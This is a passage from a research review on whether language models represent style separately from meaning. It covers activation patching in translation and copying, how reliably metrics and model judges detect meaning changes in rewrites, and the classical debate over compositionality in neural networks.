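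One steered output is more revealing than the score. Without steering, GPT-2 continued the story's opening almost as Melville did, describing the law-copyists as an interesting and somewhat singular set of men. After the researcher added a vector for Melville's style, GPT-2 described them as people whom most would find dull and tedious. The edit was supposed to change only the manner of the description, but it changed what the narrator says about how these men seem to others.

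### Two routes for copying a text

The clearest evidence for separate internal parts comes from a task with no target style, copying text from earlier in a prompt. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how language models do this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which selects information from other positions in the text. Researchers already knew that some heads copy one token at a time. Feucht's group looked for heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

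One model splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers put the word after a string of random tokens and repeated the whole sequence, so that the model would predict "waxwing" again. They recorded each head's output just before the second "w", then pasted it into another run where the first half of the prompt contained different tokens. A head that copies only the next token should help the model predict "w". If the pasted output also made "ax" more likely after the "w", the head was probably carrying information about the whole word.

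The two rankings of heads overlapped little. The best word-level heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, also tended to take their information from a word's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole word. The token-copying heads focused on the next token to copy.

The researchers then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average values. They tested the model on lists of ten words that it had to copy, translate into English, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. These were the results for Llama-2-7B:

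| Heads disabled | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-copying heads | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Concept heads | Still works | Accuracy falls | Still works |

This is a double dissociation, like the one in the image generator Flux. Copying nonsense requires the token route, because nonsense has no meaning to copy. Translating a word requires its meaning, because the tokens change. English words can be copied by either route, so the model can still copy them if it loses one. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of disabling the token-copying heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

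Next, Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, all of them token-copying heads, and asked the model to copy whole sentences. It began to paraphrase them instead. In one published example, the narrator of a novel says he has reread his comments on a poet's lines, "not without pleasure", and has often caught himself borrowing light from the poet's "fiery orb". The altered model kept the rereading, the borrowing and the orb, but rearranged the sentence and left out any mention of pleasure. In another example, Llama-3-8B with its token-copying heads disabled rewrote a Python loop as a single-line expression.

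The paraphrases are striking because no one asked for them. They suggest that a model can represent what a passage says without fixing its exact words, which any rewriter that separates content from style would need to do. But they are selected examples, and the researchers didn't count how often the meaning survived. The meaning shifted slightly where "not without pleasure" was lost, because that changes what the narrator reports about himself.

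The measured results are stronger but narrower. They show that an intervention can damage exact copying without damaging word meaning, and vice versa. But exact wording is not the same as style, and the altered model changed the wording without adopting any particular style. Word meanings alone also don't determine who did what to whom.

### Changing the concept or the language alone

Translation is a closer parallel to style transfer because it keeps the meaning and changes the form. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can vary meaning and form independently. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

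| Layer of the copied state | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the output language has changed and the concept has not. The researchers also changed the concept and kept the language. They copied states from the position of the word itself instead of the end of the prompt, and the model wrote "book" in Chinese. These experiments changed each factor and checked that the other stayed fixed, which the style studies did not do.

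These results could still arise if the model had a separate code for each word in each language, plus rules for translating between every pair of languages. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept in five input languages. If each state is a shared concept vector plus a language vector, zᵢ = z_concept + z_languageᵢ, then the average is

z_concept + (1/5) Σᵢ z_languageᵢ

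so the concept survives intact. If the codes are specific to each language, the average should be an unusable mixture. In fact, the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese even more reliably than a concept from one language. The same happened in several other models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B. Models could also write dictionary-style definitions from such averages.

The averaging test isn't quite decisive. Five language-specific codes might each give a weaker signal, but their combined signal could still be strong because all five would favor the same Chinese word. Still, a shared concept is the simpler explanation for the test and the definitions together.

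Feucht and colleagues traced the two factors to particular heads. When they copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. To change the language instead, they used "function vector" heads, which earlier research had linked to the operation a prompt requires. When they copied these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Similar heads can carry other operations. For example, copying their outputs from a list of antonyms into another prompt can make a model produce antonyms there.

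Interventions can therefore change the concept, the operation or the output language, although these experiments don't vary all three in one prompt. The two groups of heads also overlap. In both Llama models, the top-ranked concept head was also the top-ranked function vector head by a wide margin.

Other studies place some of the control over language near the output. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found that the neurons controlling output language in four models cluster in the deeper layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) changed the output language by editing a small set of features in the final layers. It also found shared internal processing across languages in models trained without a dominant language, so this sharing isn't just a result of English-heavy data. These findings are consistent with Dumas's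 if the model selects the language in its middle layers and the words later.

Models don't completely separate even the language of an answer from its meaning. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* investigates why models sometimes switch languages mid-answer. It describes one process that maintains the target language and another that represents meaning, but finds that the two interact.

### How far language resembles style

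The language experiments show that ordinary training can produce representations of form and meaning that researchers can change separately, at least for single words. The models learned this separation without the two built-in codes that early text-rewriting systems used. This makes it more plausible that models also separate style from meaning, but several reasons suggest that style will be harder to separate.

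One is the training data. People write about almost every subject in every major language, so you can infer fairly little about a text's topic from the fact that it is in Italian. The topics people discuss in formal and casual English differ much more. This kind of mismatch led Liu and colleagues' Bible classifiers to rely on content.

Languages are also easier to tell apart than levels of formality. Italian and Chinese have almost no words in common, while formal and casual English share most of theirs. A model can set the language once for a whole text, but it has to adjust formality phrase by phrase, sometimes by dropping a hedge or softening a request. Those changes can affect meaning, while replacing "book" with "libro" hardly affects it.

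Dumas and colleagues made the comparison even more favourable by using simple concepts and leaving out ones specific to a language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Brooks's example of "wore" and "passed" is more like "Waldeinsamkeit" than like a simple concept such as "book", because part of what the poem conveys depends on the choice of word.

An equivalent experiment for style would copy the hidden states for the whole nurse sentence from a prompt with an instruction to write casual English into one with an instruction to write formal English. If the model holds style and meaning separately, the output should be formal, the nurse should still be the one who did not speak, and the negation should still apply to "say". Copying just the states that carry the instruction should change only the formality. None of these steering or copying experiments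 tests both style and meaning this way.

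## How much meaning survives a rewrite

To test whether a model can change style without changing content, researchers need a reliable way to tell whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. If requests for a new style regularly change a text's meaning, the system isn't handling style and content independently. Preserved meaning would reveal less about a model's internals, since even the imaginary table of finished rewrites would preserve it.

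### Scoring the two rewrites of the nurse sentence

To measure how much meaning a rewrite keeps, researchers usually count shared words, compare embeddings, run an entailment model or ask a language model to judge. The sentence "The nurse did not say that every patient had left" is a good test for these measures. "The nurse didn't say all the patients had cleared out" keeps its meaning, while "The nurse said not every patient had left" changes it.

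Word overlap puts the two rewrites in the wrong order. A simple version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. The good rewrite scores 4/15 and the faulty one 7/11. BLEU also counts shared runs of two, three and four words. For the faulty rewrite, it gives

(7/8 × 4/7 × 2/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) × e^(1 − 10/8) ≈ 0.33

or 33 out of 100. The last factor is a penalty for being shorter than the source. The good rewrite shares no run of three or four words with the source, so two of its four fractions are zero and so is its score.

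An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Two sentences with the same meaning should each follow from the other. The table shows the word-overlap scores and the predictions a perfect entailment model would make.

| | Good casual rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| BLEU | 0 | 33 |
| Follows from the source? | Yes | No |
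| Source follows from it? | Yes | Yes, if the nurse was consistent |

The faulty rewrite doesn't follow from the source, because the nurse may have said nothing. But it would pass a check of whether the source follows from the rewrite. It would also pass a check that looked only for contradictions, since both sentences can be true at once.

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down emotional text in two modes, and how well each mode preserves meaning depends heavily on the measure used. Embedding similarity to the source was almost the same for both, at 0.846 and 0.827, but the entailment rates were 95.1% and 27.8%. The second mode adds supplementary text, which the entailment model usually labelled neutral. The faulty nurse rewrite is also neutral, so this label can't distinguish harmless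 background information from a misplaced negation.

The embedding scores for the nurse sentences would depend on the model, but similar cases suggest that many models would score the faulty rewrite higher. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added and 0.98 to a negated version.

### When a change of style looks like lost content

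In style transfer, a good rewrite is supposed to differ from its source. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) argue in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that similarity scores don't distinguish changes in style from errors in content, so the scores fall as the style changes more.

One test set contains 500 rewrites, two for each source. One rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content, while the other changes the style less but contains a deliberate error. For instance, a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president became one about lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content, and they agreed fairly well (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

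The table gives each measure's correlation with human ratings, first averaged across five existing collections of system outputs and then on the new test set.

| Measure | Existing outputs | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore, which compares vectors for individual tokens | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about each text | 0.41 | 0.21 |
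| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Pauli's own measure, with Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The last two measures take the requested style into account. Pauli's computes the probability of each token in the rewrite under instructions to restyle, paraphrase or repeat the source:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(p_styleᵢ, p_paraphraseᵢ, p_repeatᵢ)

A token lowers the score substantially only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. This scoring method worked reasonably well for most styles but not for sentiment, where the correlation was close to zero.

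The new test set is designed to be difficult for similarity scores, because the rewrites with errors are also the ones closest to their sources. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows how much this pattern can distort an evaluation. Reversing an instruction usually takes a change of only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals worded much like the original with paraphrases worded very differently, nine embedding setups almost always gave the reversals higher similarity. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high word overlap with the original, the best two setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These figures are rough, because each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind.

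Embeddings can therefore reflect a reversal in meaning, but differences in wording usually affect the score more. Frias also audited a working system that used embeddings to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. The system approved all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". An entailment model was not a reliable replacement, since it scored 0.831 on one set of examples but only 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. Guessing would score 0.5.

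### An embedding trained to ignore style

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tried to train an embedding model to ignore style and react to facts. The training and test data were 83,263 triplets. Each began with an original text, such as an encyclopedia passage, a scientific abstract or a short story. A language model then wrote a longer version in a different style, meant to keep every fact, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one near-copy, charged particles moved past a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one. Others changed a number or a quantifier, swapped cause and effect, or reordered events.

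An embedding that tracked facts should make this difference positive:

m = cos(original, restyled version) − cos(original, altered copy)

For an ordinary embedding model with 80 million parameters, m was positive in only 0.42% of 8,327 test cases. The average similarity was 0.83 for restyled versions and 0.99 for altered copies.

Adeola then trained the model to minimise

L = −log [exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ_D exp(s(A, D)/τ)]

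where s is cosine similarity, A is the original, P is its restyled version and τ is 0.05. The sum covers P, the altered copy and texts from other triplets. With just P and the altered copy at their average similarities, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 4%, and training pushes it towards 100%.

The trained model ranked the restyled version above the altered copy in only 29.37% of cases, though that is a large improvement. On a separate collection of texts in several styles, the average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96, but the model's accuracy at picking out those versions from a large pool fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. Scores for classifiers that used its vectors to predict entailment also fell, from 71% to 53%. Adeola suggests that the entailment scores fell because the training penalises missing facts, while a sentence can follow from another and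 still leave out some of its facts.

The 0.42% figure partly reflects the same imbalance in wording that Frias describes. The restyled versions averaged 574 words, against 116 for the originals, while the altered copies were almost identical to their sources. Some restyled versions also added content. In one original, a woman receives birthday greetings in French and German, and in the restyled version she is also "pleasantly surprised" by them. Training on such pairs teaches the model to ignore additions as well as style.

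### How often rewriting changes certainty

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise student essays about self-driving cars using an expert's feedback. The models' revisions moved the essays further in embedding space than the students' own revisions did, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. These distances also reflect changes in wording, so they don't show how much the meaning changed.

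In one example, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps".

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change how certain a text sounds when rewriting it. Five models paraphrased scientific findings or rewrote them as news, and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each source with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and judged whether one expressed greater certainty. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

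| Task | Rewrites that changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite it as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but Qwen3 8B's rewrite presented it as the cause. Most models increased certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, although Llama 3.3 70B more often reduced it in the medical texts. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were almost level on radiology paraphrases.

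The exact rates are uncertain because certainty is hard to judge, and agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.25. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator did, but it also counted slight shifts, many of which may not matter to a reader. The tendency to increase certainty is harder to dismiss because random judging errors should go in both directions about equally often.

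### How a rewrite can hide a change from a judge

If model judges are to replace similarity scores, they need to detect when "some" becomes "all". *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether they still detect such changes when the surrounding text changes too. The study made one change to each of 80 passages. Forty of the changes altered a modal word, such as "may" to "will", 29 altered a frequency or quantity word, and 11 made an approximate figure exact.

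Each changed sentence appeared in two versions of its passage. In the bare version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the broader rewrite, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the changed sentence, which it had to copy exactly. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They judged the broader rewrites again with a checklist of changes to look for, such as changes in negation, certainty, frequency and scope.

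The table shows how many of the altered passages each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Bare change | Broader rewrite | Broader rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among the passages with usable verdicts on both versions, rewording raised the rate of wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge rejected a broader rewrite after approving its bare version. This is more surprising because a review of 24 broader rewrites found further possible changes of meaning in 20, which should have given the judges more reasons to reject them.

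Sometimes a judge identified the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek accepted a passage in which "often" had become "always", calling this a "minor" shift that did not alter the overall meaning. It rejected the same passage when given the checklist.

These rates measure how often judges err, not how often rewriting changes meaning, because Kaliutau made the changes on purpose. The study also didn't test whether the checklist makes judges reject good paraphrases, since its only acceptable versions were copies with an added heading. It is still good evidence that a judge's standard depends heavily on the prompt. Broad checks are therefore weak evidence that meaning survived, including the single yes-or-no label that Popp and colleagues used to see whether an abstract kept its topic.

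### Personas that bring their own content

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, measured changes of content on a much larger scale. They had two models, Gemma 4 31B and Ministral 3 14B, rewrite user messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people. Some of the messages came from real users and others from synthetic conversations. The prompt told the models to ask for exactly the same thing and not to add anything from the persona's background. Another model then compared about 2.37 million of the rewritten messages with their sources:

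| Result | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0% |
| Added content | 18.5% |
| Dropped content | 4.1% |
| Changed the scope of the request | 3.5% |

By a looser standard, 97.2% kept the core request. Two of the researchers labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement on whether a message made the same request was 0.60, and the model's agreement was 0.60 with one of them and 0.41 with the other. In nine cases the researchers agreed with each other but not with the model, and the model's label was stricter in eight of those, so the true rate of change may be somewhat below 26%.

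Some of the additions are substantial. A request for examples of situations that call for quick decisions, rewritten in the voice of a policy adviser on asylum, became a request for examples about asylum cases. Other additions are harder to classify. A rewrite in the voice of a recruiter at a financial technology company described a homemade pie as a "fintech" version with performance indicators for flavour, and two of three verdicts were still that the request was the same.

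With more detailed personas, more rewrites adopted the persona's style but slightly fewer kept the user's intent. On 800 prompts, the share that adopted the style rose from 3.1% with no persona to 69.2% with a 280-word profile, while the share that kept the intent fell from 99.8% to 96.1%. The fall came almost entirely from prompts that also changed language. But this test of intent was lenient, and across the full collection it passed 91.5% of the messages that the stricter test flagged.

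For the prompts that changed language, the system translated each message before restyling it, so the two steps can be compared. Three judges found that the translations kept the request in 95.6% to 98.7% of cases. After restyling, the request was exactly the same in only 61.5% to 78.0% of messages. Doan and colleagues conclude that the differences arise during restyling. This fits the idea that models can separate meaning from language more easily than from style.

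### Which losses researchers have measured

A single score for meaning preservation combines several kinds of change, and researchers know much more about some kinds than others. The table separates data on how often changes occur in actual rewrites from the results of tests in which researchers made the changes deliberately.

| Kind of change | Rate in actual rewrites | Planted changes |
|---|---|---|
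| Facts | 18.5% added content and 4.1% dropped it (Doan and colleagues) | Adeola; Pauli and colleagues |
| Negation and scope | No separate rate | Frias |
| Who did what | No separate rate | Pauli and colleagues |
| Certainty | 12.5–75.3%, depending on model and task (Belem and colleagues) | Kaliutau |
| Emphasis | No separate rate | None |

In Doan's results, "scope" means how much the user asks for, not what a negation applies to. The gaps in the middle of the table matter because changes to negation and roles are easy to miss. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists sentences with either change among the near-identical ones that a strict check of meaning must reject. HyperStyler's raters estimated roughly how much of the content matched, so they could easily have given a high score to a rewrite with one misplaced negation.

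Emphasis may be the hardest part of meaning to measure because it is often part of the style. A rewrite can keep every fact but move the main point into a subordinate clause. Whether this counts as a loss of meaning depends on whether we treat emphasis as style or content.

### What might cause the changes

Models may represent style and content in overlapping ways. If the same direction in a model's hidden states makes prose more fluent and its claims more certain, a push towards fluency will also remove hedges. This would explain why certainty tends to change in one direction, why rewrites lose some content when the persona is stronger, and why instructions only partly help. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and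 increases and decreases became about equally common.

The same results could come from poor instruction-following. A model may represent the difference between "may cause" and "causes" but give it too little weight when it writes. Doan and colleagues found that, with no persona to imitate, Ministral still added content to 8.9% of messages and Gemma added none, so a requested style can't explain Ministral's additions in that condition. Belem and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may also reward decisive answers, but they didn't test this. They tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

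In other cases, the user may have asked for the change in certainty. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) includes requests for a "cautious tone" while forbidding any change to the facts, so it treats hedging as style. News writing also has its own conventions about certainty, but the human-written news versions of Belem's scientific findings changed certainty only 23.9% of the time, well below the models' rates. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the human writers had other information and goals. Genre also can't explain the changes in plain paraphrases, where no one asked for a new style.

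To distinguish overlapping representations from poor instruction-following, researchers would have to look inside the model during a rewrite. They could give it matched sentences with "may cause" and "causes", then use a probe to measure how certain the claim is in the hidden states just before the model writes the verb. If the hidden states still distinguish the two sentences but the outputs don't, the model has kept the information and failed to use it. If a steering vector for formality also changes the certainty of the output while the source and instruction stay the same, overlapping representations are the better explanation.

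## Whether recombining style and meaning shows compositional representation

If a language model could change how formal a claim sounds without changing how certain the claim is, or anything else about its meaning, the model would represent style and meaning separately. But its representation of the meaning might still have no parts. The album of photographs and colour filters also had two independent factors, yet it contained no description of what any photograph showed.

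The dispute over whether neural networks can represent meanings with parts is older than neural style transfer. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks can do so only by implementing a "classical" system, which stores symbols and combines them by rules, as a computer program does. Supporters of neural networks replied with counterexamples, including a network that rewrote sentences.

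### What the classical view requires

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from systematicity. Anyone who speaks English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book could easily know one and not the other, because the tourist has to learn each line separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that people who can think one of these thoughts can think the other because both thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles.

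Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, sets out the two conditions that make a system classical in their sense:

1. It builds complex representations from simple ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on the structure.
2. Its operations respond to that structure. A rule that infers P from "P and Q", for instance, works whatever P and Q are.

A classical rule for casual English might turn "X did not say that P" into "X didn't say P", for any speaker X and any clause P. It would work even on clauses nobody has written before. It couldn't move the negation in the nurse sentence to "every patient", because it copies P unchanged.

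Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made the requirement stricter in 1990. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they count one expression as a classical part of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. Nobody can write "dog bites man" without writing "dog", so "dog" is a classical part of that sentence. As Aydede reconstructs their reasoning, a part that isn't there can't cause anything, so no operation could respond to it.

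### Two codes that allow free recombination

A small example shows how little free recombination tells us about parts and roles. Give each word a vector, and add a fourth number for style:

dog = (1, 0, 0, 0)
bites = (0, 1, 0, 0)
man = (0, 0, 1, 0)
casual = (0, 0, 0, 1)

If the content of a sentence is the sum of its word vectors, "dog bites man" is (1, 1, 1, 0). Adding the casual vector gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting it restores the formal version. The same casual vector works for every sentence in this toy language. A probe can recover the style from the fourth number and the words from the first three, and either can change without affecting the other.

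But "man bites dog" is also (1, 1, 1, 0). Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, explains that this happens whenever a network gives every concept its own fixed unit and represents a combination just by activating the units involved. Such a network represents "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" identically.

Arbitrary codes could replace the sums, such as (4, 0, 7, 0) for "dog bites man" and (2, 9, 1, 0) for "man bites dog". The casual vector would still work, and the codes would now distinguish who bit whom. However, nothing in them would reflect that both sentences are about a dog. Learning one code would not help a system interpret the other, just as with the tourist and the phrase book.

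Checking roles in the output would detect the first code, and testing on new sentences would detect the second. The argument from free recombination relies on varying the style over many contents. This detects neither code unless the researchers also check roles and use contents that combine parts in new ways.

### Binding words to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a code that keeps the parts and also records their roles. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, calls it the tensor product representation. It has a vector f for each filler, such as "dog", and a vector r for each role, such as the one who bites. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table. We then add the tables for all the pairs:

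T = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

Take dog = (1, 2) and man = (3, 1), with biter = (0.6, 0.8) and bitten = (0.8, −0.6). The two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. For "dog bites man", the top left entry of T is 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3, and the full tables are

dog bites man: T = [[3, −1], [2, 1]]
man bites dog: T = [[2.6, 1.8], [2.2, −0.4]]

The two sentences now have different codes made from the same ingredients. To find out who did the biting, multiply the table by the biter vector. For the first sentence this gives

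(3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2)

which is the vector for "dog". Multiplying by the bitten vector gives (3, 1), which is "man".

We can also swap the roles without finding out what fills them. Multiplying either table on the right by

S = [[0.96, 0.28], [0.28, −0.96]]

turns it into the other one. S depends only on the role vectors, so it would do the same for a nurse and a patient, or for two words that the system had never combined before. This is a simple case of an operation that responds to structure, and it works systematically because of how the code combines fillers and roles.

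The bilinear model of images also multiplied two vectors, but it bound one whole style to one whole content without dividing the content into parts. Smolensky's scheme uses multiplication to bind fillers to roles within the content. A table can itself fill a role, such as the role of what the nurse did not say, although plain tensor products need larger tables for each level of nesting. The vectors for roles and fillers can both be spread over many units, as in the example, where no single number stands for "dog" or for "biter". Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* presents the method as a general way for networks to represent symbolic structures.

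Fodor and McLaughlin objected that such a code lacks classical parts. The vector for "dog", (1, 2), appears nowhere in the table for "dog bites man", so "dog" isn't a classical part of that representation. According to Aydede, they granted that the code has parts in an extended sense, but accused Smolensky of confusing a code that has structure with one that merely represents it. The swap matrix S makes their causal argument hard to accept in general. Multiplying by S reverses the roles without first writing out either filler, and this works because of how the table encodes the roles.

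The example shows that such a code is possible, but not that a network would learn one or use it to rewrite anything.

### A network that turned active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers took up this challenge with an early experiment in rewriting text, turning sentences like "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John". This keeps the content and changes the form. Unlike many changes of formality, it can't be done by replacing words one at a time, because the two names have to change places while keeping their roles.

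He used two networks. The first was a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), an earlier design that encodes a sentence as a vector of fixed size. Each word was a list of 13 numbers. The RAAM took three such lists, passed them through a layer of 13 units, and learned to reproduce all 39 numbers. The 13 values in the middle layer then encoded all three words. Because this code was the same size as a word, it could be used as one of the three inputs, so the network could encode phrases within sentences. This was necessary for passive sentences, in which "is loved" formed a separate phrase.

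The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which made 125 active sentences and 125 matching passive ones. Chalmers trained the RAAM until it could encode and decode all 250.

The second network, which had 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, did the rewriting. It received the code for an active sentence and had to produce the code for the passive version, so it never received the separate words. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the remaining 50. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs to the correct passive sentence. A network trained to turn passives into actives also got every test sentence right.

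Chalmers concludes that a vector with no explicit parts can support an operation that depends on sentence structure, which contradicts Fodor and McLaughlin. He also concludes that the network isn't merely implementing a classical system, because it transforms the code directly, whereas a classical system would first take the sentence apart. He adds that if the network had memorised the 75 pairs as unrelated facts, it should have done no better than chance on the other 50.

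### What the passive experiment proves

The score of 50 out of 50 is good evidence against memorisation, but the test was easier than it sounds. Each word in a given slot occurs in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so the chance that a random 75 of them would leave out any word in any slot is less than one in a billion. The rewriting network had therefore almost certainly seen every word in every position where it was tested. Recombining those words takes more than retrieving memorised sentences, but less than using "John" as an object after seeing it only as a subject.

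The RAAM had also learned to encode the test sentences before the test began. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers himself noticed that the RAAM generalised poorly when he trained it on only a random sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this to his choice of word codes, not to the design of the network, and reports 100% generalisation with different codes.

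A further limitation matters more for today's models. Leaving out the details of the squashing function g, the RAAM computes

code = g(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three inputs. The same word meets different weights in different slots, so "John" in the first slot and "John" in the third leave different traces in the code. Chalmers supplied those slots, and he also specified how each sentence divides into phrases. The network learned to use roles that its design had already marked for it, much as the first image methods used a definition of style that their designers had written down. A language model trained on running text has to work out for itself who did what.

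Fodor and McLaughlin raised a different objection that would apply even if the network had done all this unaided. They think systematicity is a law about minds, so a theory has to explain why it must hold, not just how it could. Someone could wire a network to represent "a loves b" whenever it represents "b loves a", but they could just as easily wire one to represent "a loves b" only when it represents an unrelated thought or, in their example, the last of the Mohicans.

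Chalmers replies that this argument would also apply to human brains, because a brain with different wiring might not be systematic. He says a theory needs to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why normal development produces it. He thinks connectionists had found such properties by then but had not explained how they develop. Hadley points out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were right, probably no existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

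For language models, this missing account would be a theory of training. A single model that swaps roles correctly shows that its architecture allows systematicity. If models with different random starting weights and different training texts all became systematic, that would suggest that something about training causes this. It is reasonable to ask for such a theory, but a given model could represent the nurse sentence compositionally even if nobody could explain why it had to.

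The two sides never agreed on who had won. *On being systematically connectionist* says that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity non-classically. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that Smolensky's solution did not work. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defended the original challenge, including against critics who deny that thought is systematic.

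Aydede thinks part of the dispute rests on a mistake both sides make. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original two conditions don't require a system to store its parts in any particular way. If a network like Smolensky's or Chalmers's met both conditions, it would be a new and interesting kind of classical system rather than an alternative to one. Aydede leaves open whether any network had met them. If this is right, whether language models are classical matters less than whether they meet the two conditions.

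### Combining several changes of style

Modern tests of combination mostly measure whether a model can make two changes at once. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) built *STYLEPTB* for this from the Penn Treebank, a set of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. They defined 21 small changes, such as putting a sentence in the future tense, making it passive, removing a prepositional phrase or emphasising the verb. The collection has 59,767 sentence pairs for single changes and another 35,887 for 32 combinations.

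They also propose that styles have parts. They took 50 informal sentences with formal rewrites and tried to turn each into its formal version using only their 21 changes, plus fixes to spelling and capitals. This worked for 72% of the pairs, and 48% needed more than one change. However, some of the 21 changes alter the content. One replaces a verb with its opposite, so that "He noted" becomes "He ignored".

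GPT-2 was fine-tuned to follow control tokens, one for each kind of change. For the voice token, 0 leaves the voice unchanged, 1 changes active to passive, and 2 changes passive to active. The tense token has four values. To ask for a future passive, the user sets both tokens, and the model should turn "The nurse called the patient" into "The patient will be called by the nurse".

The table compares three ways of making two changes. The scores are BLEU against the correct answers.

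| | Future tense and passive | Past tense and phrase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two single-change models, one after the other | 6.5 | 51.0 |
| One model, trained on single changes only | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| One model, trained on combinations too | 18.5 | 56.4 |

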